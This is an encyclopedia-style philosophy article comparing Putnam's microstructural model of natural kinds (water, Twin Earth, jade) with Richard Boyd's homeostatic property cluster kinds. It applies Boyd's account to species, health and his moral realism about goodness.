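# Homeostatic property cluster kinds, microstructural essences and the extension of value concepts

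## Kinds, extensions and the model of water, to 1975

The theory of homeostatic property cluster kinds is one account of what decides whether an old word covers a new case when people learn something new about the world. A simpler account takes water as its model. On this account, "water" applies to whatever has the molecular structure H2O, so people should decide whether an unfamiliar liquid is water by finding out its structure. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many other words, including species names and perhaps "good", apply to things because of properties that causal processes keep together. The choice between the two models matters for the concepts people use to evaluate things or guide choice, called value concepts, such as well-being, cruelty, or death in its moral and legal use, because people go on acting on these concepts after their picture of the world has changed.

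A kind is a grouping of things that supports inference from some members to others. The extension of a term is the set of things to which it correctly applies, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Re-extension means settling what an existing concept applies to after the world, or someone's understanding of it, has changed. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam did most to make water the standard example of a kind. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) cautioned that calling an extension a "set" is a heavy idealisation. Any object is either in a mathematical set or out of it, whereas "tree" has many borderline cases, and the line between clear and borderline cases is itself fuzzy.

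### Kinds and inference

Kinds are useful because they support inferences. For example, someone who identifies a lump of metal as gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and that most acids will not affect it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*). A property or generalisation is projectible when people can reliably extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. Sharing a property is not enough to make a kind. White things share a colour, but John Stuart Mill denied that they form a kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). His view is plausible because studying snow teaches people little about paper.

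Nelson Goodman showed that observed cases alone cannot settle which properties are projectible. In one version of his invented word "grue", a thing is grue if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if someone observes it after 2050 and it is blue. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue. The same evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green", which leads people to expect green emeralds after 2050, and "all emeralds are grue", which leads them to expect blue ones. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it more, and successfully. W. V. Quine answered in 1969 that projectible terms pick out kinds, that kinds rest on similarity, and that natural selection has shaped human standards of similarity by trial and error. Both answers explain why people trust "green", but they leave open what the members of a kind have in common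 that makes predictions about them succeed.

One candidate is an essence. Philosophers still use the distinction John Locke drew in 1690 between real and nominal essences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, the real essence of a substance is the underlying cause of its observable qualities. The nominal essence is an abstract idea that people form when they notice similar qualities in several objects. The nominal essence of gold might be the idea of a yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible body, while its real essence is the arrangement of tiny parts that makes it yellow and heavy. Locke thought that people sort things by nominal essences because they cannot see the real ones. He also seems to have doubted that science could do more than speculate about real essences, though scholars dispute this.

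If nominal essences sort things into kinds, re-extension is simple. A person compares the new case with the idea, and the word applies if the qualities match. Many philosophers held a descendant of this view well into the twentieth century. Putnam (1970) set out one version in *Is Semantics Possible?* in order to attack it. On this version, the meaning of "lemon" is a conjunction of properties P1, P2, ..., Pn. It is then true by meaning alone that lemons have each of these properties and that anything with all of them is a lemon. So no discovery could show that a fruit with all of these properties was not a lemon.

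### Water and Twin Earth

The American philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this picture first for names, in lectures he gave in January 1970 and published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that a description can either give a synonym for a name or merely fix its reference by picking out the thing named. "Hesperus" names a body that people saw at a certain place in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" names one that they saw in the morning. Both are the planet Venus. Another planet might have been in the evening position, but it would not have been Hesperus, because speakers use the name for Venus even when they talk about situations in which Venus is somewhere else. Kripke called such a term a rigid designator. Astronomers had to look at the sky to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but given that it is, it could not have been otherwise. Kripke thought the same can hold of what makes a thing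 the thing it is, and said that "one might very well discover essence empirically."

Putnam had independently reached similar conclusions about substances. Hacking argued in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* that the two started from the same point but ended with very different theories, though philosophers have often spoken of a single Kripke–Putnam theory. *Externalism without Essentialism* recounts how Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's essentialism. The views they shared by 1975 are enough for the model of water.

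Suppose someone points at a glass and calls the liquid in it water. The act presupposes that this liquid is the same liquid as most of the stuff that other speakers have called "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the definition. Putnam wrote the relation "same liquid" as same_L and analysed it in two parts: x bears same_L to y just in case x and y are both liquids and they agree in important physical properties. Normally the important properties are structural ones, which specify what the liquid ultimately consists of and how its parts combine to produce the qualities that people notice. Whether two samples stand in this relation may take any amount of scientific work to find out. The condition for being water is then:

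In every possible world, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid (same_L) as the entity referred to as "this" in the actual world.

The last four words make the actual samples the standard for every case, real or imagined. Without them, "water" would apply in each imagined world to whatever filled the lakes there. The structure that the samples share becomes a microstructural essence, an inner physical structure that is necessary and sufficient for membership in the kind.

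Putnam tests the idea with the story of Twin Earth, which he had already told in *Meaning and Reference* (1973). Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like Earth, and people there speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and seas has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst like water, and is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same in both places. Once they had analysed the liquid, they would see that it is not water and report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

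Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, before either planet had any chemistry. Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth are duplicates in appearance, feelings and thoughts, and Oscar2 believes about "water" everything that Oscar1 believes about water. Putnam held that Oscar1's word nevertheless already applied to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ. Nothing in their heads could account for the difference, so the extension of a kind term depends partly on the world and not only on the speaker's state of mind. An English speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake, and a chemist of 1850 who refused to call it that would have been correcting the mistake without changing the word's meaning.

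Putnam defended giving modern theory authority over what an earlier speaker meant by imagining Archimedes with a piece of metal, X, that no test known in ancient Greece could have told from gold. X might have separated into two metals when melted, or vaporised at a different temperature from gold. Archimedes could have watched these experiments without knowing any modern theory and seen that X behaved unlike the rest of what he called gold. Putnam thought that Archimedes would then have doubted that X was gold, and would have given up the claim on learning that its structure was different. The argument is therefore partly a claim about what speakers intend. Putnam admitted that he could not be certain about words in ancient Greek, but he was confident about present-day English, though psychologists and philosophers have since run experiments on how people use "water".

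It follows that a new case belongs to the kind if and only if it has the structure that the normal samples share, even when its appearance and past usage suggest otherwise. This rule is appealing in large part because it makes re-extension a matter of discovery, so people who disagree about a case can settle it in a laboratory.

Putnam hedged the rule himself. He wrote that a hidden structure "generally" determines membership, and he thought that how important a property is depends on the speakers' interests. In some contexts "water" means the chemically pure liquid, and in others it means the stuff in Lake Michigan. Someone who uses XYZ as water may call it water. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had silicon-based chemistry, whether to call them tigers would depend on context.

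### Jade

The rule also depends on the samples sharing one structure, and sometimes they do not. "Jade" applies to two minerals: jadeite, a compound of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History, recounts the history of the word. In the sixteenth century Spanish conquistadors learned of a stone that Mesoamericans wore as an amulet against colic. They called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", and a French misprint turned this into *pierre le jade*. By the middle of the next century the American sources had disappeared, and Europeans gave the name to the stone of carvings arriving from China. The geologist A. G. Werner described the traditional Chinese carving stone in 1780 and named it nephrite. In 1863 the chemist Augustin Damour analysed a Chinese carving in a somewhat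 harder stone, found it was a different mineral, and named it jadeite. In 1881 he discovered that the original Mesoamerican stone was also jadeite.

The rule "find the structure and follow it" does not settle which mineral "jade" names. It would pick out jadeite if applied to the first samples the Spanish named, and nephrite if applied to the stone Chinese carvers had traditionally used. Speakers kept the word for both. Some inferences still hold for jade as a whole. Both minerals form fine, interlocking crystals, which according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Jade (Jadeite, Nephrite)* make jade one of the toughest gem materials, so a carver's experience with one piece is a fair guide to working the next. But a chemical analysis of one piece is not a fair guide to the composition of the next. The projectibility of "jade" therefore depends on the property being projected, and for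 this reason many philosophers deny that jade is a natural kind of mineral.

Putnam argued that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, as there are two kinds of jade, and travellers to Twin Earth would have reported that its lakes held the XYZ kind. XYZ has the same chemistry in this case as in the original Twin Earth story, but here some of it was among the local samples when the word "water" came into use. So the extension of a kind term depends on historical accident as well as structure, and anyone applying the rule must first decide which samples count.

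Samples can also have so many structures, or so little in common beneath the surface, that structure becomes irrelevant. In that case, Putnam held, a thing belongs to the kind if it has enough of the superficial characteristics. He found real examples in medicine, where the clear cases of some diseases shared only a cluster of symptoms. Tuberculosis, by contrast, turned out to have a common cause. In 1975 doctors were still arguing about whether multiple sclerosis did too.

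### Species

Putnam extended the model of water to living things, with the genetic code in the place of H2O. He believed that in the main sense of the word a fruit must have the genetic code of a lemon to be a lemon, whether or not the speaker has heard of genetics. This was the natural way to extend the model, but it is hard to reconcile with biology.

Nearly all philosophers of biology now reject essences of this sort for species, although some, such as Michael Devitt, dissent. *When Traditional Essentialism Fails* (Wilson, Barker and Brigandt 2007) reviews the reasons. The rejected view holds that all and only the members of a kind share an essence, that the essence causes the traits typical of the kind, and that knowing the essence helps to explain and predict those traits. Gold's atomic structure is an essence in this sense.

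Variation is the main difficulty. Samples of copper differ in size and shape, but chemists can ignore these differences without losing anything they need. Tigers also differ from one another, and a biologist who ignored their differences could not explain how tigers came to be as they are. Natural selection often works on differences between members of a population, and when the members no longer vary in a trait, selection on that trait stops. The biologist Ernst Mayr used the term "population thinking" for attention to such differences, and contrasted it with "typological thinking", which treats individuals as examples of a type. In 1980 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the physical sciences had understood variation as deviation from a natural state, and that after Darwin it became part of the causal explanation.

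Species also change gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with chlorine and argon, whose nuclei have seventeen and eighteen protons, with no atom in between. A lineage of animals can pass from one form to another over many generations without any comparable step, and the boundaries between species are often vague. Locke expected gaps between genuine species but saw smooth gradations, and concluded that people had drawn the existing lines themselves.

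Genes are hidden and help to produce visible traits, as an essence would, but a gene could be the essence of a species only if it occurred in all members of the species and in nothing else. Suppose that every living tiger carried a certain gene. Zoologists would still count a cub that lost it by mutation as a tiger, because the cub would have tiger parents and could grow up to breed with other tigers. A related species could also have the gene, inherited from a common ancestor. Wilson and colleagues make the more general point that typical traits can be missing in some members and can vary over space and time, and that no trait is definitive of the kind.

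These objections are not equally strong. Wilson and colleagues thought that the variation built into biological kinds rules out a traditional essence, and that the objections from vague boundaries, mutation and change over time miss the main problem. They seem right about vagueness at least, since Putnam had already allowed that extensions have fuzzy edges. They also warned against the familiar story that biologists were all essentialists until Darwin freed them, which historians have shown is wrong about important figures, including Linnaeus. The case against species essences has to rest on what species are like, whatever earlier naturalists believed.

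Species names support many inferences, although some philosophers concluded that species are not kinds. A gardener who has grown sunflowers can predict that the next ones will do best in full sun and moist, well-drained soil, and that they will draw some toxic substances, such as arsenic and lead, out of the ground. Sunflowers' properties occur together reliably enough for prediction, even though no structure is common to all and only sunflowers. Putnam's fallback does not fit sunflowers well either, because it applies when samples share only surface features. Members of a species also share ancestry and often interbreed, which helps explain why their traits occur together.

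Boyd proposed that the cluster of properties and its causes define the kind. To classify a strange plant, a biologist would then ask how many of the typical properties it has and whether the same processes produced them. For some plants, there might be no settled answer.

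## Boyd's definition of a cluster kind, 1979 to 1991

Boyd came to cluster kinds from a puzzle about imprecise language in science. Scientists often use a term before they can define it. For example, psychologists described the brain as a kind of computer before they could list the ways the two are alike. If a term refers only to what fits its definition, it is unclear what such descriptions are about. In *Metaphor and theory change*, Boyd (1979) defended this use of language. He argued that some metaphors help scientists develop theories even in fairly mature sciences, and that metaphor is one of many ways scientists fit their language to the causal structure of the world, a process he called accommodation. In *Metaphor in science*, a reply to Boyd (online 2012), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn noted that Boyd had started from Max Black's work on metaphor and Kripke's and Putnam's essays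 on reference.

Kripke and Putnam had explained how "water" could refer to H2O before anyone knew any chemistry. Boyd thought that the definition of a kind might turn out to be something other than a hidden structure. He modeled this alternative on an idea from ordinary-language philosophy, which studied how people use everyday words. Some ordinary-language philosophers held that a term can be defined by a list of properties and applies to anything that has enough of them. For example, a lemon is typically yellow, sour and thick-skinned, but a green lemon is still a lemon. On this theory, speakers know which properties are on the list, and which combinations are enough, because they understand the word. These philosophers saw no fault in a word having some indeterminate cases.

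In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) kept the list and the indeterminate cases but rejected the claim about understanding. He doubted that any term fits the ordinary-language theory, because he doubted that people can know any significant truths from their concepts alone. In his version, the properties belong together because something causes them to occur together, and people must investigate the world to find out which properties belong.

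In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) reached the same theory by starting from the traditional account of kinds. On that account, a few properties define a kind, but the kind is useful because many other properties go along with them. Boyd asked whether the whole family of correlated properties could define the kind instead. If it can, the correlations do not have to be perfect, and a thing can belong to the kind if it has most of the properties but not all.

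The philosopher Ian Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, called the theory the best recent contribution to the subject of natural kinds, but he disputed Boyd's account of its ancestry. Boyd had treated his clusters as much the same as Ludwig Wittgenstein's "family resemblances", such as the overlapping similarities that connect the things people call games. Hacking replied that Wittgenstein had contrasted family-resemblance words with the names of species, which are Boyd's favourite examples. He also denied that earlier writers on natural kinds had insisted on necessary and sufficient conditions. Bertrand Russell had compared natural kinds to neighbourhoods in topology (roughly, regions of points that lie close together), and Hacking thought that Boyd's clusters explained this idea. If Hacking is right, the new part of the theory is its causal explanation of why the properties cluster, since Russell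 and others had already tolerated exceptions.

### The cluster and its causes

Boyd never set out the full theory in one place. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, traced it through nine papers, most of which use it to argue for something else. The 1988 essay is mainly about whether goodness is a real property, and Boyd described its passage on clusters as a summary of work in progress. He credited much of his thinking on the subject to conversations with other philosophers, especially Kristin Guyot. The passage lists eleven numbered conditions. Boyd invited readers to confirm that all eleven hold for "healthy" and "is healthier than", but did little of the checking himself.

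Boyd's condition 1 is that the properties in a family F occur together in an important number of cases, although logic doesn't require them to. For example, people who can climb stairs without losing their breath also tend to sleep well, eat well and recover quickly from colds, but a person could have any one of these properties without the others.

Condition 2 explains why the properties occur together. Typically, some of them tend to promote the others, or underlying processes maintain them, or both, so the pattern is not a statistical accident. Boyd called this homeostasis, the biological term for how a body keeps its internal state steady, and noted that the word is usually a metaphor but sometimes literally true. It is literally true of health. When blood sugar rises after a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, which lowers it. The properties that people notice also support one another.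 Sleep helps the body fight infection, and someone free of infection can exercise, which improves sleep.

Condition 3 is that many of the properties, acting together and with the mechanisms, produce effects that matter for theory or practice. For example, healthy people are more likely to survive an operation, so knowing that a patient is healthy helps a surgeon predict the outcome. Condition 10 adds that these effects are important enough to make the kind a natural one, by which Boyd meant a kind suited to induction and explanation.

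Without this requirement the definition would admit too much. Magnus discusses the philosopher Dominic Murphy's worry that chartered accountants also share properties for a causal reason, since they have all passed the same exams. If every cluster with a cause were a natural kind, the label would be useless. On Magnus's reading, Boyd avoids this because he counts a kind as natural when it helps people predict and explain things, which not every causal cluster does. Causal clusters are also only one way in which the world can supply such kinds. Electrons are a natural kind but not a cluster of this sort, because every electron has exactly the same mass and, as far as physicists know, no underlying process keeps it at that value.

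Conditions 4 and 5 connect the cluster to a term t, which applies to things in which most of the properties in F cluster homeostatically. The term has no analytic definition (one true by virtue of meaning alone). Its natural definition consists of all or part of F together with some or all of the mechanisms. People have to find out which properties and mechanisms belong in it, and Boyd thought this was often a hard theoretical question.

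The mechanisms that produce a cluster of properties can affect whether something belongs to the kind. A patient in intensive care may have normal temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen because drugs and machines keep them normal. We would not call the patient healthy, because the processes that usually produce these readings have failed. A doctor who inferred from the readings that the patient could go home would be wrong.

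Some of the mechanisms lie outside the individual. Boyd had written the conditions as if the properties and mechanisms all belonged to one sort of thing, such as an organism. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that this did not fit his own account of goodness, which combines properties of people, relationships and whole societies. Boyd agreed, and thought her point also applied to species. It seems to apply to health too. A baby may avoid measles partly because most of the neighbours have had the vaccine, which is a fact about the population.

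### Partial and indeterminate cases

The remaining conditions deal with things that have only part of the cluster. Condition 6 is that a thing may have some of the properties and lack others, or some of the mechanisms may not be working. For example, a woman may feel well, sleep well and run every morning, but have high blood pressure. Condition 7 is that the weight of each property and mechanism is a theoretical question, which the meaning of the word does not settle. Before anyone could measure blood pressure, the woman's neighbours would have called her healthy. Doctors now know that high blood pressure damages the arteries and makes a stroke more likely, so they have good reason to say that she is less healthy than she feels. Boyd stressed that medicine can decide problem cases in ways that at first seem wrong.

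Under Boyd's condition 8, the answer in a partial case, where there is one, typically depends on particular facts about how the mechanisms operate, what the background conditions are and what the partial cluster causes. The answer will therefore typically differ between possible worlds, even if the thing has the same part of the cluster in each. For example, in a world where human arteries could withstand any pressure without damage, the woman would be perfectly healthy. On Putnam's account, whether something is water does not vary in this way, because its structure settles the question in every possible world.

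Condition 9 is that many cases have no answer, even given all the relevant facts and true theories. Suppose one man controls his diabetes well and runs marathons, while another has no disease but tires quickly and often catches colds. Medical theory may not rank either man as healthier. Boyd concluded that some statements about complex kinds are neither true nor false. He thought realists should expect this, because terms that follow the causal structure of the world will be vague wherever that structure has no sharp boundaries.

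Under condition 11, any rule that made a kind term significantly less vague would make it pick out a less natural kind. The more precise term would either draw distinctions that are irrelevant to causation or induction, or ignore similarities that are relevant.

Boyd supported this with a thought experiment about a statistical study. Researchers comparing two medical treatments have to say, for nearly every pair of patients, which of the two is healthier, including pairs that medical theory does not rank. They have to invent a rule for these pairs, and they try to find one that favours neither treatment. But a natural kind is supposed to favour some conclusions over others, as sorting emeralds by "green" instead of "grue" does. Boyd called this a bias, without meaning it as a criticism. The researchers want a neutral rule because they recognise that no causal boundary runs through the cases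 they are dividing.

The thought experiment makes condition 11 plausible for health, but the condition does not follow from the others. When doctors began to define tuberculosis by the bacterium that causes it, the term became sharper and more useful for prediction. The same could happen with any kind that seems to meet the other ten conditions. Anyone who claims that a sharper term would always be less natural is therefore predicting that investigators will not find a single cause behind the cluster. This prediction looks safe for health, since many separate processes keep people healthy.

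Boyd held that being precise about an indeterminate case means describing in detail how it is like typical members of the kind and how it is unlike them. A doctor can report the marathon runner's blood sugar, his risk of complications and his running times without deciding whether he is healthier than the other man. Boyd took the same view of populations partway between a parent species and a new one. He thought that a sharp line between the two species would hide the gradual change that a biologist needs to explain.

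### The two versions of the list

Boyd published another version of the list in *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999). This version replaces the condition about possible worlds with the claim that a cluster is individuated historically, which means that it can stay the same cluster while its properties and mechanisms change. The properties required for membership can then vary over time or from place to place, while the definition of the term stays the same. Magnus reports that Boyd also called the distinction between natural kinds and natural individuals "merely pragmatic" in this essay.

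A healthy person today has a body temperature of about 37°C, and a temperature of 34°C is a medical emergency. Suppose that over thousands of generations human bodies slowly came to run at 34°C, and that the heart, the enzymes and everything else adjusted as they did. A temperature of 34°C would then be part of the healthy cluster. On the 1999 version, "healthy" would have kept one definition throughout. Later doctors would apply the word to people whom today's doctors would treat as emergencies, and both groups would be using it correctly.

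The 1988 and 1999 conditions call for different but compatible ways of judging new cases. Applying the 1988 condition means examining the causes operating where the new case is found, because the same partial set of properties can be classified differently in different surroundings. Applying the 1999 condition also means examining the kind's history, because the kind may have changed since its properties were correctly listed, and a thing that doesn't match the old list may still belong to it.

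Magnus distinguished kinds whose members all share an origin from kinds whose members can arise separately, as long as the same type of cause holds each of them together. Mallards share an origin, so a duck on another planet with no ancestors from Earth would not be a mallard, however closely it resembled one. Water can form independently on two planets and still be the same kind. Health could belong in either group. If it only requires processes of the right type, an alien organism could be healthy in the same sense as a person. If the cluster belongs to the history of life on Earth, a doctor who called the alien healthy would be extending the word to something outside the kind.

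Boyd's historical condition also gives no way to tell changes that preserve a cluster from changes that replace it with a new one. The purpose of kinds suggests that a cluster has survived if what people learned about its earlier members is still a good guide to the later ones. But this test gives answers in degrees, and a cluster that changes for long enough will probably reach a stage where nobody can say whether it is still the same one.

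### Reference as epistemic access

If nobody yet knows the definition of a term, something other than the definition has to connect the term to its kind. Boyd's name for this connection was epistemic access, which the author of *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (2010) described as a focal point of Boyd's 1979 essay. The 1988 formula, which he offered as a rough one for normal cases, comes to this:

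A term t refers to a kind k if and only if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with t approximately true of k.

The typical mechanisms Boyd listed are that people have fairly accurate ways of recognising members of the kind, at least in easy cases, that they pass on roughly true beliefs about it, and that they defer to experts. He said that when such mechanisms are in place, the properties of k regulate the use of t. He added that using t must give people significant access to k and not to other kinds.

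The word "healthy" fits the formula well. Ancient Greek physicians wrongly believed that health was a balance of four fluids in the body. But they could recognise fevers, wounds and wasting diseases, and they taught their students what they had seen. Later physicians examined more patients and corrected many of the mistakes. Because people's health kept influencing what physicians said about it, the Greek word and its modern translations can refer to the same thing, even though Greek and modern physicians would define it very differently. Boyd held that two communities may define a kind differently and still refer to the same one. His example was physicists in Newton's tradition, who referred to mass and energy although they were badly wrong about space and time.

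Boyd built on Putnam's account of reference but relied less on the first samples. In his version, a word's connection to what it refers to depends on a tendency that continues for as long as people use the word, so a bad first sample or a false early theory does less harm. His account still does not guarantee that a word refers to a single kind. Two minerals shaped what Europeans said about jade, and people learned true things about both. In such a case the word may refer partly to each, an idea Boyd took from the philosopher Hartry Field.

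The formula depends heavily on the phrase "approximately true", which is hard to make exact. In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, Boyd considered the objection that any consistent theory is approximately true in some respect. If every respect counted, nearly any word would refer to nearly anything. A realist can answer that only relevant respects count. Newton's mechanics, for example, was right about the motion of slow bodies and about some fundamental laws, and these successes helped physicists develop the theory of relativity. But Boyd saw that realists rely on today's science to pick out the relevant respects, and so could be accused of simply choosing the ones that suit them. He replied that historians legitimately explain other events in the same way.

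A related objection is that the account is circular. To show that physicists have epistemic access to electrons, a realist has to describe how electrons affect instruments, and that description comes from the theory of electrons. Boyd answered that philosophers should compare whole packages of philosophical and scientific claims, and that a realist's package may properly include scientific theories the realist takes to be true. This may not persuade someone who doubts that electrons exist. The circularity matters less when the question is what "healthy" applies to, because people who ask that usually accept most of medicine already.

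### The two models side by side

Boyd argued in 1991 that people should let facts about the world determine a word's definition to the extent that they use the word for induction or explanation, so not every word works like "healthy". The definition of "gene" should contain few conventions, while that of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary. Many words are mixed, such as "legally married in New York State". Its definition depends partly on consent, a psychological notion that people use to explain behaviour, and partly on arbitrary rules about who counts as an ordained member of the clergy.

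Water may not fit the model that philosophers have based on it. Its molecules interact in changing ways, so it is more than a collection of separate H2O units, and Magnus, following Hilary Kornblith, thought it could count as a cluster kind. Boyd remarked in 1999 that the formula "water = H2O" had misled philosophers about what natural kinds are. The table compares Boyd's model with Putnam's well-known, simpler account of water.

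| | Model of water | Cluster model |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes membership | The inner structure that the normal samples share | Enough of the properties in the cluster, together with the mechanisms that keep them together |
| Whether boundaries are sharp | Yes, provided that the samples share one structure and that structure has no intermediate forms | No. Some cases are indeterminate even for someone who knows all the facts |
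| What counts as discovery | Finding the shared structure | Finding which properties and mechanisms belong to the definition, and how much each one counts |
| What to do with a new case | Examine its structure, and apply the term if the structure matches | Find out which of the properties it has and what sustains them. If theory gives no verdict, describe how the case is like and unlike typical members |

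## Goodness as a cluster of human goods, 1988 to 2003

Boyd published his conditions on cluster kinds as part of a defence of moral realism. He took moral realism to be the view that moral statements are true or false, at least approximately, that their truth is largely independent of anyone's moral opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning, together with ordinary factual reasoning, is often a reliable way to find out which are true. Many people who accept similar claims about chemistry doubt them about morality, because cultures disagree about right and wrong, some moral disputes never seem to end, and people reason about morality from what their upbringing taught them. Boyd thought these facts would be less damaging to realism if goodness were a cluster kind.

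### Homeostatic consequentialism

Consequentialists judge actions, policies and character traits by their results. Boyd's version, which he called homeostatic consequentialism, starts from human needs. Some needs are physical or medical. Others are psychological or social, and Boyd thought these probably included love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and physical recreation. A human good is something that satisfies an important need. Boyd expected that it would be hard to establish empirically which needs people have.

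Boyd then claimed that these goods occur together in a wide range of circumstances, partly because they support one another when people have them in balance. For example, someone with friends is more likely to hear about a job, and a steady job gives them more control over their life and some money to spend with friends. The support stops if the job takes eighty hours a week. Social and psychological mechanisms also keep the goods together. Boyd's tentative list of these mechanisms included attitudes of mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, rituals, customs and rules of courtesy, and ready access to education and information.

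The cluster belongs to a society rather than a single life. Boyd claimed that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's. For instance, a town that teaches every child to read will later have nurses who can follow a prescription. Boyd stressed this because a cluster confined to each person's own life would suit an egoist, who cares only about his own good.

On this view, moral goodness is the cluster of goods together with the mechanisms that unify them. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to bring about the goods or to develop and sustain the mechanisms. A nurse who treats an infection brings about one of the goods. An election clerk who counts votes honestly helps to sustain democracy, which is one of the mechanisms, even if her work satisfies no one's needs that evening.

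Boyd compared moral practice to designing cars. Buyers want economy, performance, handling, comfort and durability. These can conflict, since a more powerful engine usually burns more fuel, but a car can have a moderate amount of each. A good designer works within those limits, and good engineers also invent ways to give a car more of every quality. Similarly, a morally concerned person tries to balance the human goods and to improve the mechanisms so that the goods conflict less. Paid parental leave, for example, makes it easier for people to look after a baby without giving up their work.

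Boyd gave no formula for trading one human good against another, so two societies could presumably balance these goods differently without either being worse. Similarly, a sports car and a family van can both be well designed, although they balance the same qualities differently.

### What a moral realist has to explain

Boyd wanted to defend moral realism with arguments he had used to defend scientific realism. He listed five constraints that an account of morality must satisfy for those arguments to apply.

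The account must explain how people started out with moral beliefs close enough to the truth for later reasoning to improve them. People often reason about morality by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. If all the original beliefs were worthless, this method would only make people's errors consistent. Boyd replied that evolution and basic psychology make it unsurprising that people can recognise many of their own and others' needs, whereas seventeenth-century chemists who believed that matter consists of tiny particles had made a lucky guess. He concluded that moral knowledge is easier to explain than scientific knowledge. This conclusion seems hasty, because a slave owner could know perfectly well that the people he enslaved were hungry and still think that their hunger mattered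 very little. Even if evolution explains how he knew their needs, it doesn't obviously explain how he could learn that those needs matter.

Moral reasoning also needs something to play the role that observation plays in science, and Boyd answered that observation itself does this. People observe others, partly through sympathy, and themselves through introspection. They also learn from history, which Boyd treated as a series of messy social experiments. They could not have learned how democracy helps to unify human goods before the first limited democracies existed, and he thought that only the lessons of those democracies allowed people to see how morally peculiar slavery was.

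The third constraint is that moral words must need definitions that people discover by investigation rather than settle by convention. "Good" meets this constraint if it refers to a cluster whose details nobody fully knows. The fourth is that goodness must to some extent regulate what people call "good", which is Boyd's condition of epistemic access. He argued that translators already assume this, since they recognise a foreign word as a moral one by its use in discussions of human goods and harms. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argued that treating moral words like the names of natural kinds leads to relativism.

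Boyd considered the objection that, in the sixteenth century, the interests of kings and aristocrats seem to have regulated talk about the divine right of kings, and the well-being of everyone else had little to do with it. He accepted this history but argued that the doctrine could only have helped kings if people also used the language of rights to discuss the real needs of ordinary people. Similarly, nobody would accept forged banknotes if there were no real ones. This explains how a word can refer to human well-being even though powerful people often misuse it, but not how much they can misuse it before it stops referring to well-being.

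### Moral questions without answers

Boyd's fifth constraint concerns moral questions that have no determinate answer. A realist may accept such questions only if the nature of goodness explains why they arise. On the cluster model, such questions arise about goodness as they do about health, because an act can promote some human goods and damage others.

Boyd did not think that every stubborn dispute is of this kind. Moral questions, like questions in economics or sociology, are often hard because the evidence is messy and class interests distort people's judgement. He believed that nearly all disagreements about ordinary cases would disappear if people agreed about the other facts, including facts about human nature and whether there is a god. The rest would mostly be about imaginary cases, with a few about real ones, and he thought that most of these remaining disputes have no answer.

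This led Boyd to an explanation of why rival moral theories usually agree about real cases. Suppose a doctor lies to a patient about a test result. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise well-being, will usually object because the patient may make a bad decision and stop trusting doctors. A follower of Immanuel Kant will object because the doctor has not respected the patient as a person who makes her own choices. The theories weigh these goods differently, but in real life the goods go together. Now suppose that the patient will die happily tonight and nobody will ever discover the lie. In this invented case the goods no longer go together, so the theories give different answers. Boyd thought that both theories go wrong by trying to give the word "good" sharp boundaries that it doesn't have.

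The theories may also agree because philosophers test them against common judgements about ordinary cases and revise the ones that fail. They would then tend to agree about such cases even if there were no cluster. But Boyd's explanation also predicts where the theories will disagree.

Accepting that some questions have no answer creates a practical problem. A biologist can describe a borderline population and leave it unclassified, but the doctor has to either speak to the patient or keep silent. Describing her own case in the same way will help her see what is at stake. If the answer is indeterminate, though, she will have to decide on some other basis.

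### Goods that conflict

Boyd called his theory a "worked example", meant to show that moral realism is plausible and defensible. He thought supporters of other moral theories could defend moral realism in a similar way. He acknowledged that his theory depends on optimistic empirical claims about the unity of human goods and about how well people can come to understand themselves. His interest in moral realism began in the movement against the Vietnam War, and he said that left-wing groups' optimism about social progress had influenced his views.

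He described a case that would prove him wrong. In it, there are two stable ways for a society to hold human goods together. In one, families and neighbours look after everyone but leave people little control over their own lives. In the other, people are free to live as they like, but many are lonely. Each society neglects some good to a degree that people today would find unacceptable, and no reform could combine the advantages of both, because the conflict comes from fixed features of human nature. Each society also shapes its children's needs, so those who grow up in the first feel a stronger need for family approval, and those who grow up in the second for independence.

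In that case, Boyd said, moral realism as people ordinarily understand it would be false. "Good" would refer partly to one arrangement and partly to the other, and many moral arguments would continue because the speakers had not noticed the ambiguity. He still thought each society's moral beliefs could be true or false of its own arrangement. Those beliefs would help create the needs that made them true, but only through ordinary causes, much as a widespread belief in exercise can make a population fitter.

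Ordinary conflicts between goods do not show that this is our situation, because a cluster can be imperfect and better institutions may remove a conflict that once looked permanent. But this reply also makes Boyd's optimism hard to test, since its defenders can always hope for better institutions. In the 1988 essay he mostly appealed to the plausibility of his claims and offered little systematic evidence that the goods cluster.

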